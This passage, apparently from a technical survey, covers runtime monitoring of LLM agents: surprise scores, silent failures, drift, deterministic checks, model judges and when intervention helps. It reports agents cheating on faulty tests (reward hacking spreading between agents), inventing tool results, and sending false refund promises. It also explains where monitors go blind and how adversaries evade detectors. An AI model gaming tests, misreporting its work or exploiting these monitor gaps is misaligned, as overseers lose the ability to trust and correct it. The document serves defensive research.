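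Dubey then added nine measurements of content, including how much a result differs from the query, whether it agrees with the session's other results, whether it begins as valid JSON (a common format for structured data) and whether its words suggest that it is on topic. Over 313 sessions with corrupted content, recall rose from 27% to 58%, and for malformed data alone it rose from 14% to 90%. The new measurements did not help in frameworks where the corruption left the text of the results unchanged.

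The gain also depended on how Dubey combined the measurements. Recall reached 58% when the content measurements could raise an alarm by themselves, but only 45% when they shared one false-alarm budget with the older measurements. An extra alarm cannot lower recall but can add false alarms, so anyone who copies the first design should measure the false-alarm rate of both alarms together.

These measurements detect text that is broken or off topic. Suppose `read_policy` returns last year's rules, which allowed refunds for 60 days instead of 30. The document is on topic, correctly formatted and worded almost the same as the current one, so none of the nine measurements would change much.

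A plausible wrong number can be impossible to detect from the trace. Suppose a customer paid $38 for a kettle, but a database fault makes `search_orders` return $48, the price of another popular kettle. The agent refunds $48. The trace could be identical to that of a healthy session in which the customer bought the $48 kettle. Because a surprise score is calculated from the trace, both sessions would then get the same score, whatever the formula. Only a record from outside the trace, such as the payment provider's record of the original charge, can distinguish them.

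The argument fails if the right value appears elsewhere in the session. If the customer's message mentions $38, a predictor with access to the message could assign $48 a low probability. Xu and colleagues' false payment identifiers left similar evidence when the true identifier had already appeared.

Agents that query databases make many errors that surprise monitors miss. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes queries that run without an error but group the data by the wrong column or leave out a required filter. In another example, the agent says in its explanation that it excluded trial accounts, but its query includes them. A program that compares the explanation with the query could find this contradiction, but a monitor that predicts only latency, output length and the next tool could not.

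*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* measured the harm from a single wrong argument in a tool call. The same model did each task twice, and in one run a value in its first tool call was replaced with a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester for London. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52% without the replacement to 75% with it. In the 376 pairs where the altered run had no failed calls, the share rose from 26% to 71%.

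The paper's error-counting monitor fired on 3.2% of 374 sessions with a corrupted call and on 3.5% of sessions running the same tasks without one. This monitor does not score surprise, so a better one might detect more. But the result shows that error flags carry almost no information about this kind of fault.

A monitor could still catch the fault later if the agent noticed the odd result and changed course. But in 157 of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct value.

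### Failures in which nothing happens

Naagarajan and Streif tested activation distance on 660 customer-service sessions from SILENT-Bench, their benchmark of silent failures. The agent runs on Llama 3.1 8B and works for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. A session counts as a success only if it leaves the database in the right state, which just 64 sessions did.

Naagarajan and Streif replayed the other 596 failures to find the first step after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right database. Only 66 (11%) had such a step. In the rest, the agent stopped when it could still have reached the goal. In one session with a larger model, the agent looked up an airline customer and then handed the case to a human without making the change the customer needed.

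A surprise monitor can miss an omitted step because it scores only the steps an agent takes. Suppose the refund agent looks up an order and then, instead of issuing the refund, emails the customer that a colleague will be in touch. The email scores 2.84 bits, the same as any other email after an order search, and the missing refund gets no score.

The shop could add "end of session" to its transition table as a possible next step. If no healthy session ended right after an order search, an agent that stopped there without replying would score about 12 bits of surprise. The monitor would still miss the failure if the agent sent a polite email before stopping.

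The results on SILENT-Bench show how little most signals help. A dash marks a signal without separate figures.

| Signal | AUROC, all sessions | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the model's activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Repeated calls and repeated text | 0.670 | – | – |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Tool transitions absent from healthy sessions | 0.619 | – | – |
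| Distance of the text from healthy text | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

The method in the fifth row is the closest to the refund agent's transition table, and it did worse than counting steps. The repetition detector's check for repeated calls found them in only 27% of failures and in 14% of successes. The check can miss agents that give up early, because they have no reason to repeat a call.

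Text distance worked better on airline and shop conversations separately than on both together, probably because a single average over both doesn't describe either kind well.

The judge, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, labeled 99% of the sessions failures, so Naagarajan and Streif ranked the sessions by the probability it assigned to failure. The ranking was still no better than chance. Some tasks require no change to the database, so a successful session can end in the same polite handover as a failed one, and the judge could not inspect the database. A stronger model with database access might do much better.

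Even activation distance lost most of its advantage when no visible sign of failure remained. Naagarajan and Streif removed every session with a tool error from a mixed set of runs, which left 73 failures and 62 successes. Activation distance then had an AUROC of 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720). Text distance had an AUROC of 0.582, and its interval included chance. Operators without access to a commercial model's activations therefore have no signal that clearly worked in this test.

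Confident wrong answers are another kind of silent failure. On arithmetic and financial questions that agents answered with a calculator, activation distance had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, depending on the model and task. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that a wrong answer usually shifts the model's internal state less than giving up does.

### Why session length is the score to beat

Counting steps requires no model, baseline or training data. If a monitor ranks sessions no better than step count does, its forecasts add nothing to the ranking.

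Many monitors also measure session length by accident. Suppose a monitor gives every step a random score and rates each session by its highest score. If a failed session has 12 steps and a healthy one has 6, each of the 18 steps is equally likely to have the highest score, so the failed session gets the higher rating with a probability of 12/18. If all failed and healthy sessions had these lengths, the monitor would have an AUROC of 0.67 without measuring anything about the agent's behaviour. Running totals can have the same bias, because they have more steps to increase over in a longer session.

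One way to test for this is to remove the part of the score that length explains. Naagarajan and Streif did this with a regression on the logarithm of transcript length, and the AUROC of activation distance fell from 0.787 to 0.679. More than a third of activation distance's advantage over chance had come from something that correlates with length. The AUROC of text distance fell to 0.543. A team with enough data could instead compare failed and healthy sessions with the same number of steps.

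Failed sessions have to be compared with successful ones on the same kind of task. On airline tasks, failing agents worked longer before giving up, so a long transcript was a sign of failure. In retail, failed sessions were slightly shorter than successful ones, so a rule that flags long sessions would do worse than chance. A monitor tested only on airline sessions could look good just because its scores rise with session length, which wouldn't help in retail.

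A step count can't flag a session for being long until the session is already long, which is a large disadvantage for a live alarm. A monitor with the same AUROC as the step count could still be worth running if it raised its alarms several steps earlier. Evaluators should therefore report how early a monitor's alarms come, as well as how much it improves on step count.

Claims about finding the faulty step need a similar check. If no action made the goal unreachable, SILENT-Bench by convention labels the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step. As a result, always naming the last step was right for 96% of the retail failures in one set, while picking the step with the most unusual activations was right for 12%. On failures where replay confirmed a decisive step, the last-step rule's accuracy fell to near chance.

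### Natural failures and invented results

Seven of Dubey's 11 natural failures were silent stops like these. A silent stop leaves fewer steps for surprise to build up, which may help explain why the monitors ranked the whole set at or below chance.

The monitors caught one of the three invented counts, but this is weak evidence that they can detect them. Even after Dubey refitted the monitor, it flagged 36% of healthy sessions, and flagging a third of all sessions at random would catch one invented count in three on average.

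Dubey planned a larger study of invented results and decided in advance that it needed at least ten cases. The 55 sessions produced only two. Provoking the agent produced more cases but left only two healthy sessions, too few for a baseline, so the study can't estimate what fraction of invented results the monitor catches. Dubey covers these gaps with deterministic checks, such as one that tests whether the agent gave a final answer.

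Agents invent tool results much more often in some systems. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* tested 13 models in runs with corrupted calls. Depending on the model, agents reported a tool's result without calling any tool in 0% to 42.5% of sessions. Most cases occurred because the program running the agents had a flaw that let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, then accepted the answer without running the call. Fixing that flaw would prevent more of these failures than monitoring would catch.

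The refund agent shows why a transition table could miss them. Suppose the agent looks up the order, reads the policy and emails the customer that the $38 refund is on its way, without calling `issue_refund`. An agent that correctly refuses a refund makes the same three calls. The email follows a first policy lookup in a quarter of healthy sessions, so it scores 2 bits whether it contains an honest refusal or a false promise.

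Activations can help detect some invented values. In one SILENT-Bench session, the agent tried to exchange items using an order number and a gift card number made of zeros, neither of which it had looked up. The request read like a normal one, so text distance stayed low, but the activations were far from the healthy average.

A monitor may also react to the agent's comments on its own work and miss the mistake itself. Such a monitor has less to detect when the agent never realises it has failed. In one failure case that Yeh and colleagues published, their method did not give step 1 a high score but gave step 11 a very high one, because the agent said there that it had failed. In another, the scores rose steadily during a poor plan, but the method missed the wrong answer at the end.

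Silent failures seem to be common outside these tests. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems with several agents, classed 75% of the failures it recorded as silent, meaning the answer looked plausible but was unusable. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes 22 silent incidents over about eight weeks in one personal-assistant system. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the output discovered about 70% of them. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks kept passing during most of the incidents. The paper left out failures that weren't silent, so it can't show what share of all failures is silent.

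Monitors can also fail silently. In the same system, 67 checks ran empty commands for months, and a monitoring script was down for seven days. A broken monitor raises no alarms, so the agent appears healthy whether or not it is. The shop could guard against this by replaying a known loop every day and confirming that the alarm goes off.

### Slow change

A forecast based on recent steps adapts to gradual change, so a surprise monitor can miss it. Suppose one measurement of a research agent's work drifts from its starting value by a tenth of a standard deviation per step. After 40 steps it is four standard deviations away, but a forecast that each step will resemble the last is off by only an extra tenth of a standard deviation each time. This raises the average squared error from 1 to 1.01. CUSUM doesn't catch the drift either, because its allowance is larger than the extra 0.01.

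Measuring distance from a fixed healthy average would eventually detect a change like that one. It is less useful when the agent's goal drifts, because healthy sessions cover many subjects and an agent can move from one ordinary subject to another. Dubey found that every monitor that scored surprise step by step missed slow goal drift, although the main monitor caught most abrupt changes of goal. Only a measure of each session's consistency with itself responded to slow drift, and it responded weakly.

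A baseline that keeps updating can also absorb the drift, as the refund agent's did with weekly refitting. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated an agent that chose among six tools. From step 50, the share of low-risk tools fell gradually from 75% towards 15%, though no call broke a rule. One detector compared the latest 30 steps with the agent's own history. Its score peaked at 0.388 around step 261, then fell to 0.270 by the end of the 300 steps while the drift continued, because the history now included drifted steps. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes the same loss of sensitivity in statistical baselines for network security.

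Fernandez also scored the agent against a fixed record of its first 50 steps. This score was still rising at the end of the run, but it did not pass the alarm level until step 256, about 200 steps after the drift began. A fixed reference avoids one cause of missed drift, but it does not make detection quick.

In another simulation, the agent kept roughly the same mix of tools but went from passing its tasks through one layer of other agents to passing them through five. A detector that counts tools doesn't measure the number of layers. The simulations drew tools at random from set probabilities and used no language model, so they illustrate the mechanism but can't show how often real agents drift this way.

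### Misconduct that has become normal

Suppose a faulty instruction has led the refund agent to ignore the 30-day limit since launch, so that 250 of the 1,000 direct refunds in the baseline were late. Another late refund would score 4 bits, compared with 8.64 bits when only ten were late. If the shop corrected the instruction, the agent would start refusing late refunds, and the monitor might raise alarms about this correct behaviour.

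An adversary who can influence the signals a monitor reads may also evade detection by keeping them within the normal range. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* covers eleven evaluations, only one of which tested attackers who adapt.

Misconduct can also become normal because agents copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that only rule-breaking code could pass. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents who saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated.

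Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, let each agent see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. In networks where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Vaid did not test any monitors, so what follows is an inference. Suppose a monitor can recognise this kind of cheat as a separate type of step, and engineers fit its baseline on the whole group. A cheat scores 5.6 bits at the 2% rate seen among agents without a cheating neighbour. It scores 3.2 bits if 11% of the group cheats, and 1.7 bits, below the CUSUM allowance of 3, if 30% does. If the engineers instead fitted the baseline only on agents who had seen an accepted cheat, a new cheat would score about 0.1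 bits and honest work 4.1, so the monitor would flag the agents that followed the rules.

Choosing "healthy" sessions by their test results would make this worse. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so a baseline of sessions that passed all the tests would contain only sessions in which the agent cheated.

How far this would go depends on the models and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, the habit did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted.

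Engineers who monitor a group of agents can reduce the risk by fitting the baseline on agents that work alone and whose results someone has checked by hand, then comparing the group's behaviour with that fixed baseline over time. Comparing each agent with its current neighbours would show little once most of them cheat.

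## Deciding what an alarm should trigger

An alarm helps only if something responds to it, and the response can also do harm. If every alarm ended the refund agent's session, the shop would cut off about 500 healthy sessions a day to stop 8 bad ones. It would stop some of the bad ones only after the money had gone.

The shop has six possible responses, listed here from least to most disruptive:

| Response | Effect on a healthy session | When it is suitable |
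|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | None | At any precision, if nobody needs to act quickly |
| Queue the session for review | None, but it takes staff time | Staff can read the alarms and still repair the harm |
| Ask the agent to re-check | An extra model call, and a risk that the agent abandons a right answer | Tests show that re-checking spoils few good sessions |
| Roll back and retry | Repeated work, with the same risk | The system can undo every step since the checkpoint, and most alarms are true |
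| Require approval | A wait until someone answers | The next action is hard to undo, and alarms are rare |
| Stop the session | The task stays unfinished | Most alarms are true, or carrying on would only waste money |

The alarm limit can also depend on the next action. *AgentTether* (2026), a system that supervises agents as they run, checks whether an action departs from the agent's goal. It applies its most sensitive threshold to destructive actions and its least sensitive to information gathering, then picks the least disruptive response. The shop could similarly set a low limit for `issue_refund` and a high one for `read_policy`.

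### Before and after the action

A monitor can score a call's tool and arguments before the call runs, but the result, latency and output length exist only afterwards. An alarm about a $3,800 refund can therefore block the payment, while an alarm about an unusually slow payment comes too late to stop it. A late alarm is still useful if the call was harmless. For example, if `search_orders` returns a garbled record, the alarm can still stop the refund that would have followed.

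After a bad call, the shop's options depend on whether it can undo the effects. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an effect, such as a sent email, irreversible if the system running the agent can't restore the earlier state by itself. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as a return to a checkpoint plus compensation for whatever has already taken effect. Restoring the refund agent's conversation to an earlier point doesn't bring back the $38. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), few agent systems can undo outside effects such as payments.

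*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. The shop could also make some actions easier to repair. If it held each refund for an hour before paying, an alarm raised after the call could still cancel the payment. A delay wouldn't help with a customer export if the agent received the data at once.

Requiring approval for every action that is hard to undo creates a lot of work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, from calls that only read data to those with effects that can't be undone, such as sending content to outsiders. Its default rule requires approval for calls in the top three classes. On 1,209 recorded harmless runs, this rule triggered 1,904 approval requests, about 1.6 per run. At that rate, the refund agent would need about 16,000 approvals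 a day.

People also stop reading requests that they nearly always approve. Hyrax reports a test in which people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands from a coding agent. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks each call before it runs and aims to block irreversible or destructive actions. The shop could add a surprise monitor to a similar design and ask for approval only when a call is both hard to undo and surprising. Wrongful refunds that look ordinary would still go through.

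### When intervention breaks good runs

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that asking an agent to re-check or retry can do more harm than good, even though the agent keeps working. They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen.

When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the system intervened in one of two ways. It either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. Each run allowed 15 actions and three interventions. These are the success rates on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several sources, averaged over three runs:

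| Agent's model | No intervention | Undo and retry | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |

Undoing and retrying lowered MiniMax's success rate by 26 percentage points and left GLM's unchanged. MiniMax had 2.8 interventions per task and GLM had 2.5, so the number of interventions doesn't explain the difference. The critic was less accurate on MiniMax (an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.97 for GLM), but accuracy doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Qwen's success rate was 51% with the critic and 49% when it was interrupted equally often but at random, so most of the loss came from the interruptions themselves.

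Every run that intervention caused to fail would otherwise have succeeded within the agent's first two steps. In one, the agent immediately identified which "Roseanne" star appears in "Scream 2". The critic intervened, the agent started searching, the search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of MiniMax runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

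Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend not intervening in the first two steps, but that advice may not suit every task. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Qwen's success rate fell from 5.8% to 4.3% when the system could undo actions only late in a run, but rose when the system could undo them at any step.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of good runs that it breaks. Then

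> change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The first term counts the rescued runs and the second the broken ones. The change is positive when p × r is greater than d − p × d, which rearranges to

> p > d / (r + d)

Suppose intervening rescues 20% of the runs that would have failed (r = 0.2) and breaks 30% of the runs that would have succeeded (d = 0.3). Intervention then breaks even at a failure rate of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If 60 of 100 runs would have failed, it rescues 12 of them and breaks 12 of the other 40. If only 20 would have failed, it rescues 4 and breaks 24 of the other 80.

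The published results fit the rule. In one pass through the HotPotQA questions, Qwen failed 42 of 100, and intervention rescued 7 of those and broke 11 of the 58 good runs. That gives r = 0.17, d = 0.19 and a break-even point of 53%. The failure rate was below that, so intervention should do harm, and there were four fewer successes. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen failed 89% of the time, with r about 12% and d about 56%. That failure rate was above the break-even point of 82%, and success rose by 4.7 points.

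These checks are weak evidence for the formula, because it has to hold when p, r and d all come from the same runs. A better test is whether a pilot predicts later results. On the full set of 202 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed 94% of the time, so the pilot's r and d predict a gain of about 8 points. The actual gains were between 1.1 and 2.8 points, so the prediction had the right direction but was too large. With a success rate of 11%, one pass through 50 tasks contains only five or six successful runs that could be broken, so its estimate of d is rough. The paper's totals of 61 rescued and 62 broken runs for MiniMax across two benchmarks are also inconsistent with the large drop in MiniMax's success rate.

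For a single alarm, p is the monitor's precision, and r and d must be estimated from flagged sessions. With a precision of 1.6%, r = 0.2 and d = 0.3, intervening on all 508 of the shop's daily alarms would rescue one or two sessions and break 150. To rescue at least as many sessions as it broke, an intervention with the same r could break no more than about one in 300 healthy sessions.

The rule gives equal weight to a rescue and a break. If a failure costs the shop 100 times as much as a spoiled healthy session, the break-even point drops to 0.3/(100 × 0.2 + 0.3), or 1.5%, and intervening is barely worthwhile. That ratio might apply to a customer export, but not to a $38 refund.

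Better prediction of which runs will fail has a limited benefit. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that undoing actions only in runs that would otherwise fail would raise success on HotPotQA by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would add 7 to 11 points. The shop can't pay a refund twice, but it could have the agent draft two decisions and choose between them before paying.

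Retries can also do little for silent failures. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a small model its error messages and up to three retries. On a reading-comprehension benchmark, this rescued 76.9% of failures that had left a visible error (mostly answers in the wrong format) but only 1.3% of those that hadn't. The gap was much smaller on spreadsheet tasks (21.5% against 17.4%). If r is 1.3% and the retry breaks just 2% of good runs, the break-even point is 61%.

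Jin and colleagues could predict, with an AUROC of 0.945, which failures a retry would fix. But when they used the retry system only on runs that had failed without it, the success rate was 42.1%, compared with 41.6% when they used it on every task. Selective use caused fewer failures in runs that would otherwise have succeeded (0.87 per 100, down from 2.20), but it used 68% more tokens because the simpler system had to run first.

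### Repairing runs that a check has flagged

Dubey had more success with repair. In 120 runs, deterministic checks flagged wrong answers by recomputing totals and looking for missing calls. Dubey returned 55 wrong runs to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, then let the agent continue with different instructions.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
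| Nothing new (plain resampling) | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| A general request to re-check | 36% |
| The check's finding, with values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Plain resampling shows how many runs recover by luck, and naming the failed check added 29 points over that baseline. This was the only instruction whose advantage remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Giving the agent the values didn't help more than naming the check, even though 26 of the 55 messages contained the correct total.

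Naming the failed check raised success across all 120 runs from 52% to 73%. It recovered 25 runs and broke none, because the checks hadn't flagged any correct run. Since d was zero, the break-even point was also zero, so any recovered run was a net gain.

Surprise alarms were not used to select these runs, so the experiment doesn't show that a surprise monitor would achieve the same improvement. Such a monitor would also have sent some correct runs back for repair, and its alarms wouldn't have identified which check had failed. In a separate test, Dubey attempted a repair after each of 21 behavioural alarms. Retrying fixed 4 of the 5 runs in which the goal had changed suddenly, but no other kind of failure. When a tool was broken, the retry returned the same broken result.

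### Interrupting loops

Stopping a looping agent can be worthwhile even if the task still fails, because the agent takes fewer useless steps and a person can take over sooner. In Dubey's test, a rule that stopped looping agents ended all five loops at step 10, while without it they ran for 30 steps.

Stopping runs early also discards some good ones. In a test of *Learn then Bet* on a coding agent built on a small model, learned stopping rules saved 34% of tokens and raised the share of returned solutions that were correct from 18.3% to 21.6%. But they also stopped 13.6% of the runs that needed no intervention. If the runs that needed no intervention were the ones that would have succeeded, the operator lost about 2.5 correct solutions per 100 tasks. That may be acceptable when four runs in five fail anyway, but the refund agent succeeds far more often.

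Waiting a little gives the agent a chance to correct itself. *When to Intervene?* examined 1,403 errors by agents that used websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps, although some recoveries took dozens. The study didn't test any interventions, so it can't show how long a monitor should wait.

*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) describes ToolPulse, a program that reminds coding agents when they seem stuck. In a pilot, ToolPulse sent a reminder when an agent made the same tool call with the same arguments twice in a row. Without reminders, one model repeated a call in three cases and moved on immediately each time. With reminders, it moved on immediately in 19 of 26 cases. Three cases are too few to show that reminders did harm, but there was no sign of a benefit, so ToolPulse now waits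 for the third identical call.

Even then, the effect was modest. In the main test's 1,080 runs with reminders or other help, ToolPulse stepped in 164 times over repeated calls. The agent stopped repeating itself after 80 of these, but in 60 of those cases it later got stuck on repeated calls again. Across all the problems that ToolPulse looks for, a short reminder worked better than longer advice. Although the help changed how the agents behaved, it had little effect on whether they succeeded. They fixed 101 of 270 bugs without help and between 99 and 105 with it, depending on the kind of help.

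For the refund agent, a rule that fires on the third identical order search would act one call earlier than the CUSUM alarm, which needs three repeats after the first search. The rule also wouldn't fire when a customer has three different orders, because the search arguments would differ. The shop could send the agent one short reminder at the third identical search and hand the session to staff at the fourth. It shouldn't wait that long with `issue_refund`, since a second identical call could pay the customer twice.

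## Combining surprise monitors with other runtime monitors

Counting identical searches is a simpler way to stop a loop than scoring surprise, and other failures also have monitors that suit them better. The shop could run six kinds side by side:

| Monitor | What it reads | What the operator needs first | Cost | Failures it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed permission rule | The proposed call | A list of forbidden or limited actions | Almost nothing | Actions that are never acceptable, such as a customer export |
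| Deterministic check | The trace, sometimes with outside records | A property that a program can compute | Almost nothing to run, but engineers have to write each check | Wrong totals, invented figures, missing calls |
| Surprise monitor | Tool names, timing, lengths and text | Healthy sessions from the same agent | About a millisecond per step | Loops, spreading tool errors, sudden changes of goal |
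| Model judge | The text of a step or a whole trace | A description of bad behaviour in ordinary language | A model call, often more than half a second | Changes of goal, breaches of written instructions |
| Reader of written reasoning | The agent's reasoning as well as its actions | Access to the reasoning | A model call on a longer text | Rule-breaking that the agent discusses before it acts |
| Activation probe | Numbers inside the agent's model | Access to the model and, usually, labelled examples | Little, because the model has already computed the numbers | Behaviour that the labels cover |

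Staff can act at once on an alarm for a refund larger than the order total, because such a refund is wrong whatever else happened in the session. A surprise alarm or a judge's verdict shows only that a fault is more likely.

### Deterministic checks

Dubey ran deterministic checks and the surprise monitor on the same sessions. One check recomputed the total in the agent's answer from the tool results the agent had received. Another confirmed that the agent had made every call the task required.

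| | Total check | Total and required calls | Surprise monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, temperature 0.2 | 60% | 96% | 54% |
| Healthy sessions flagged, temperature 0.2 | 0 of 63 | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 |
| Failures caught, temperature 0.9 | 65% | 96% | 40% |
| Healthy sessions flagged, temperature 0.9 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 6 of 38 |

The results in the first two rows are biased towards the checks, because Dubey wrote the checks after reading failures from those sessions. On 120 new sessions, the unchanged checks did slightly worse. The total check caught 54% of failures, and both checks together caught 93%, again with no false alarms (0 of 64). They caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only four of eight invented answers.

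The checks also worked when Dubey ran the same tasks on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. They caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the 10 healthy sessions, whereas the surprise monitor had flagged 75% of healthy sessions after a similar switch. The checks need no baseline because an arithmetic error is wrong whichever model makes it.

The checks raised no false alarms in these 175 healthy sessions, but at 95% confidence their true false alarm rate could still be as high as 1.7%, which would give the shop 170 false alarms a day. However, an engineer can find and fix the cause of a check's false alarm, such as a delivery charge that the program left out, whereas a surprise monitor will keep raising false alarms as long as healthy sessions vary.

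Checks like these work only where a program can compute what is correct. In Dubey's tasks, the right total followed from the tool results, and each task had a known list of required calls. A program can also check some of the refund agent's work, by comparing the refund with the order total and counting the days since delivery, but it can't work out whether a customer's photograph shows a crack or whether a loyal customer deserves an exception.

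Required calls are also harder to specify for the refund agent. The shop can require a policy lookup before any decision, but it can't require a call to `issue_refund` in every session, because a correct refusal doesn't include one. To catch false promises, it could require a successful refund before any email that promises one. The program would then have to recognise promises, which would be easy if refund emails followed a fixed template.

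A check also depends on the accuracy of the records it uses. In the earlier example of a $48 refund for a $38 kettle, the order record was wrong, so comparing the refund with it would not reveal the error.

Dubey's third check tests whether a result has a form that its tool can return. For example, `issue_refund` should return "paid", "already refunded", "rejected" or "error", so any other reply suggests a fault. The check misses wrong replies that have a valid form. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy sessions and caught 46% of the sessions with corrupted context, nearly always within one step of the onset.

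A fourth check traces each stated amount of money to a tool result or to arithmetic on several results. It caught about half of the 11 cases in which Dubey provoked the agent into inventing inputs, and it flagged none of nine healthy sessions. The check has to allow arithmetic because agents add and multiply, but this also lets an invented figure pass if it equals some combination of real ones.

### Escalating to a model judge

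To catch failures that code can't detect, the usual design runs a monitor on everything and a model judge, which takes more compute, only on what the monitor flags.

Dubey tested this design in a simulation, initially assuming that the judge detected 90% of failures and raised false alarms 2% of the time. Under these assumptions, the layered system made 82% of the detections that judging every step would have made, with 8% of the judge calls.

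Dubey then measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 labelled prompts from recorded sessions. The judge detected 55% of failures (95% interval 44% to 65%) and raised false alarms 5% of the time. When the simulation used those rates, the layered system still needed only 6% of the judge calls that full judging needed, but the share of full judging's detections that it also caught fell to 43%.

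Much of the fall probably occurs because escalation gives the judge only a few looks at a failure, while judging every step gives it more. A judge that detects 90% of failures at first sight gains little from a second look, but one that detects 55% would reach 80% after two independent looks and 91% after three. A real judge may repeat its mistakes, in which case extra looks would help less than they do in a simulation.

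The judge's detection rate also varied widely by type of failure. It caught all 21 sudden changes of goal but only 18% of the failures from corrupted context. On the same dataset, the surprise monitor caught every corrupted context, so the two monitors clearly miss different kinds of failure. An operator can't rely on that result, though, because the surprise monitor did far worse on wrong documents in other datasets.

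Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model by late 2026, and a current judge may do better. But stronger models can still raise many false alarms. In the tests on hijacked agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 31% of healthy sessions.

### How a first filter limits recall

If the judge reads only flagged sessions, then

> recall of the system = (filter's recall) × (share of flagged failures that the judge confirms)

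The second factor can't exceed 1, so the system can't catch a larger share of failures than the filter does. With more stages, it still can't catch a larger share than its weakest stage does. On ATBench, Dubey's monitor flagged only 4% of the sessions in which the agent gave inaccurate information, so a system using it as the filter would miss the other 96% even with a perfect judge.

Suppose the shop puts a judge with the measured rates behind its monitor, which has a recall of 80% at a 5% false-alarm rate. Suppose also that a looser limit would catch 95% of failures while flagging 20% of healthy sessions. If the judge reads each session once and its errors are independent of the monitor's, the results for 10,000 sessions with 10 failures are:

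| Arrangement | Sessions the judge reads | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 0 | 8.0 | 500 |
| Judge alone | 10,000 | 5.5 | 520 |
| Monitor, then judge | 508 | 4.4 | 26 |
| Monitor with a looser limit, then judge | 2,008 | 5.2 | 104 |
| An alarm from either | 10,000 | 9.1 | 993 |

When the judge screens the monitor's alarms, staff have about 30 to check instead of 508, which takes three and a half hours instead of 59. But the shop then misses almost half of the failures that the monitor had caught. Loosening the monitor's limit recovers some of them, so when a judge screens the alarms, the shop should set the limit by how many sessions the judge can read, not by how many the staff can read.

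The independence assumption is probably too optimistic, because an unusual but legitimate session can mislead both monitors. If the judge wrongly confirmed the alarm on 30% of the healthy sessions it received, 150 false alarms would remain in the third arrangement instead of 26.

A judge can also dismiss correct alarms because it fails to recognise some kinds of failure. If ten sessions fail because of corrupted context and the monitor flags them all, a judge that recognises 18% of such failures will dismiss about eight of the alarms. It makes more sense to let the judge veto only the kinds of alarm it judges well. Alarms from failed deterministic checks should bypass it.

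If the judge also reviews a random 5% of unflagged sessions, the system can catch at most 81% of failures, up from 80%. The sample is more useful for estimating what the filter misses, but that takes time because only two failures a day remain among the shop's 9,492 unflagged sessions. A 5% sample would contain one about every ten days.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google sells a filter of this kind for agents that run on its platform. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a light statistical pass over all traffic, followed by a language model that examines the unusual sessions in depth. The filter was in private preview in September 2026.

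Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers of detection. The first uses statistical and small machine-learning models to flag outliers. The second analyzes each flagged session and produces a verdict with a written explanation. The third examines individual tool calls, including the history of their parameters.

In Pogorelec's example, a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails and no explicit policy forbids one, so an error count or a permission rule might not flag the session. But the pattern of calls is unusual enough for the first layer to send the session to the language model, which can then assess whether the user had a good reason.

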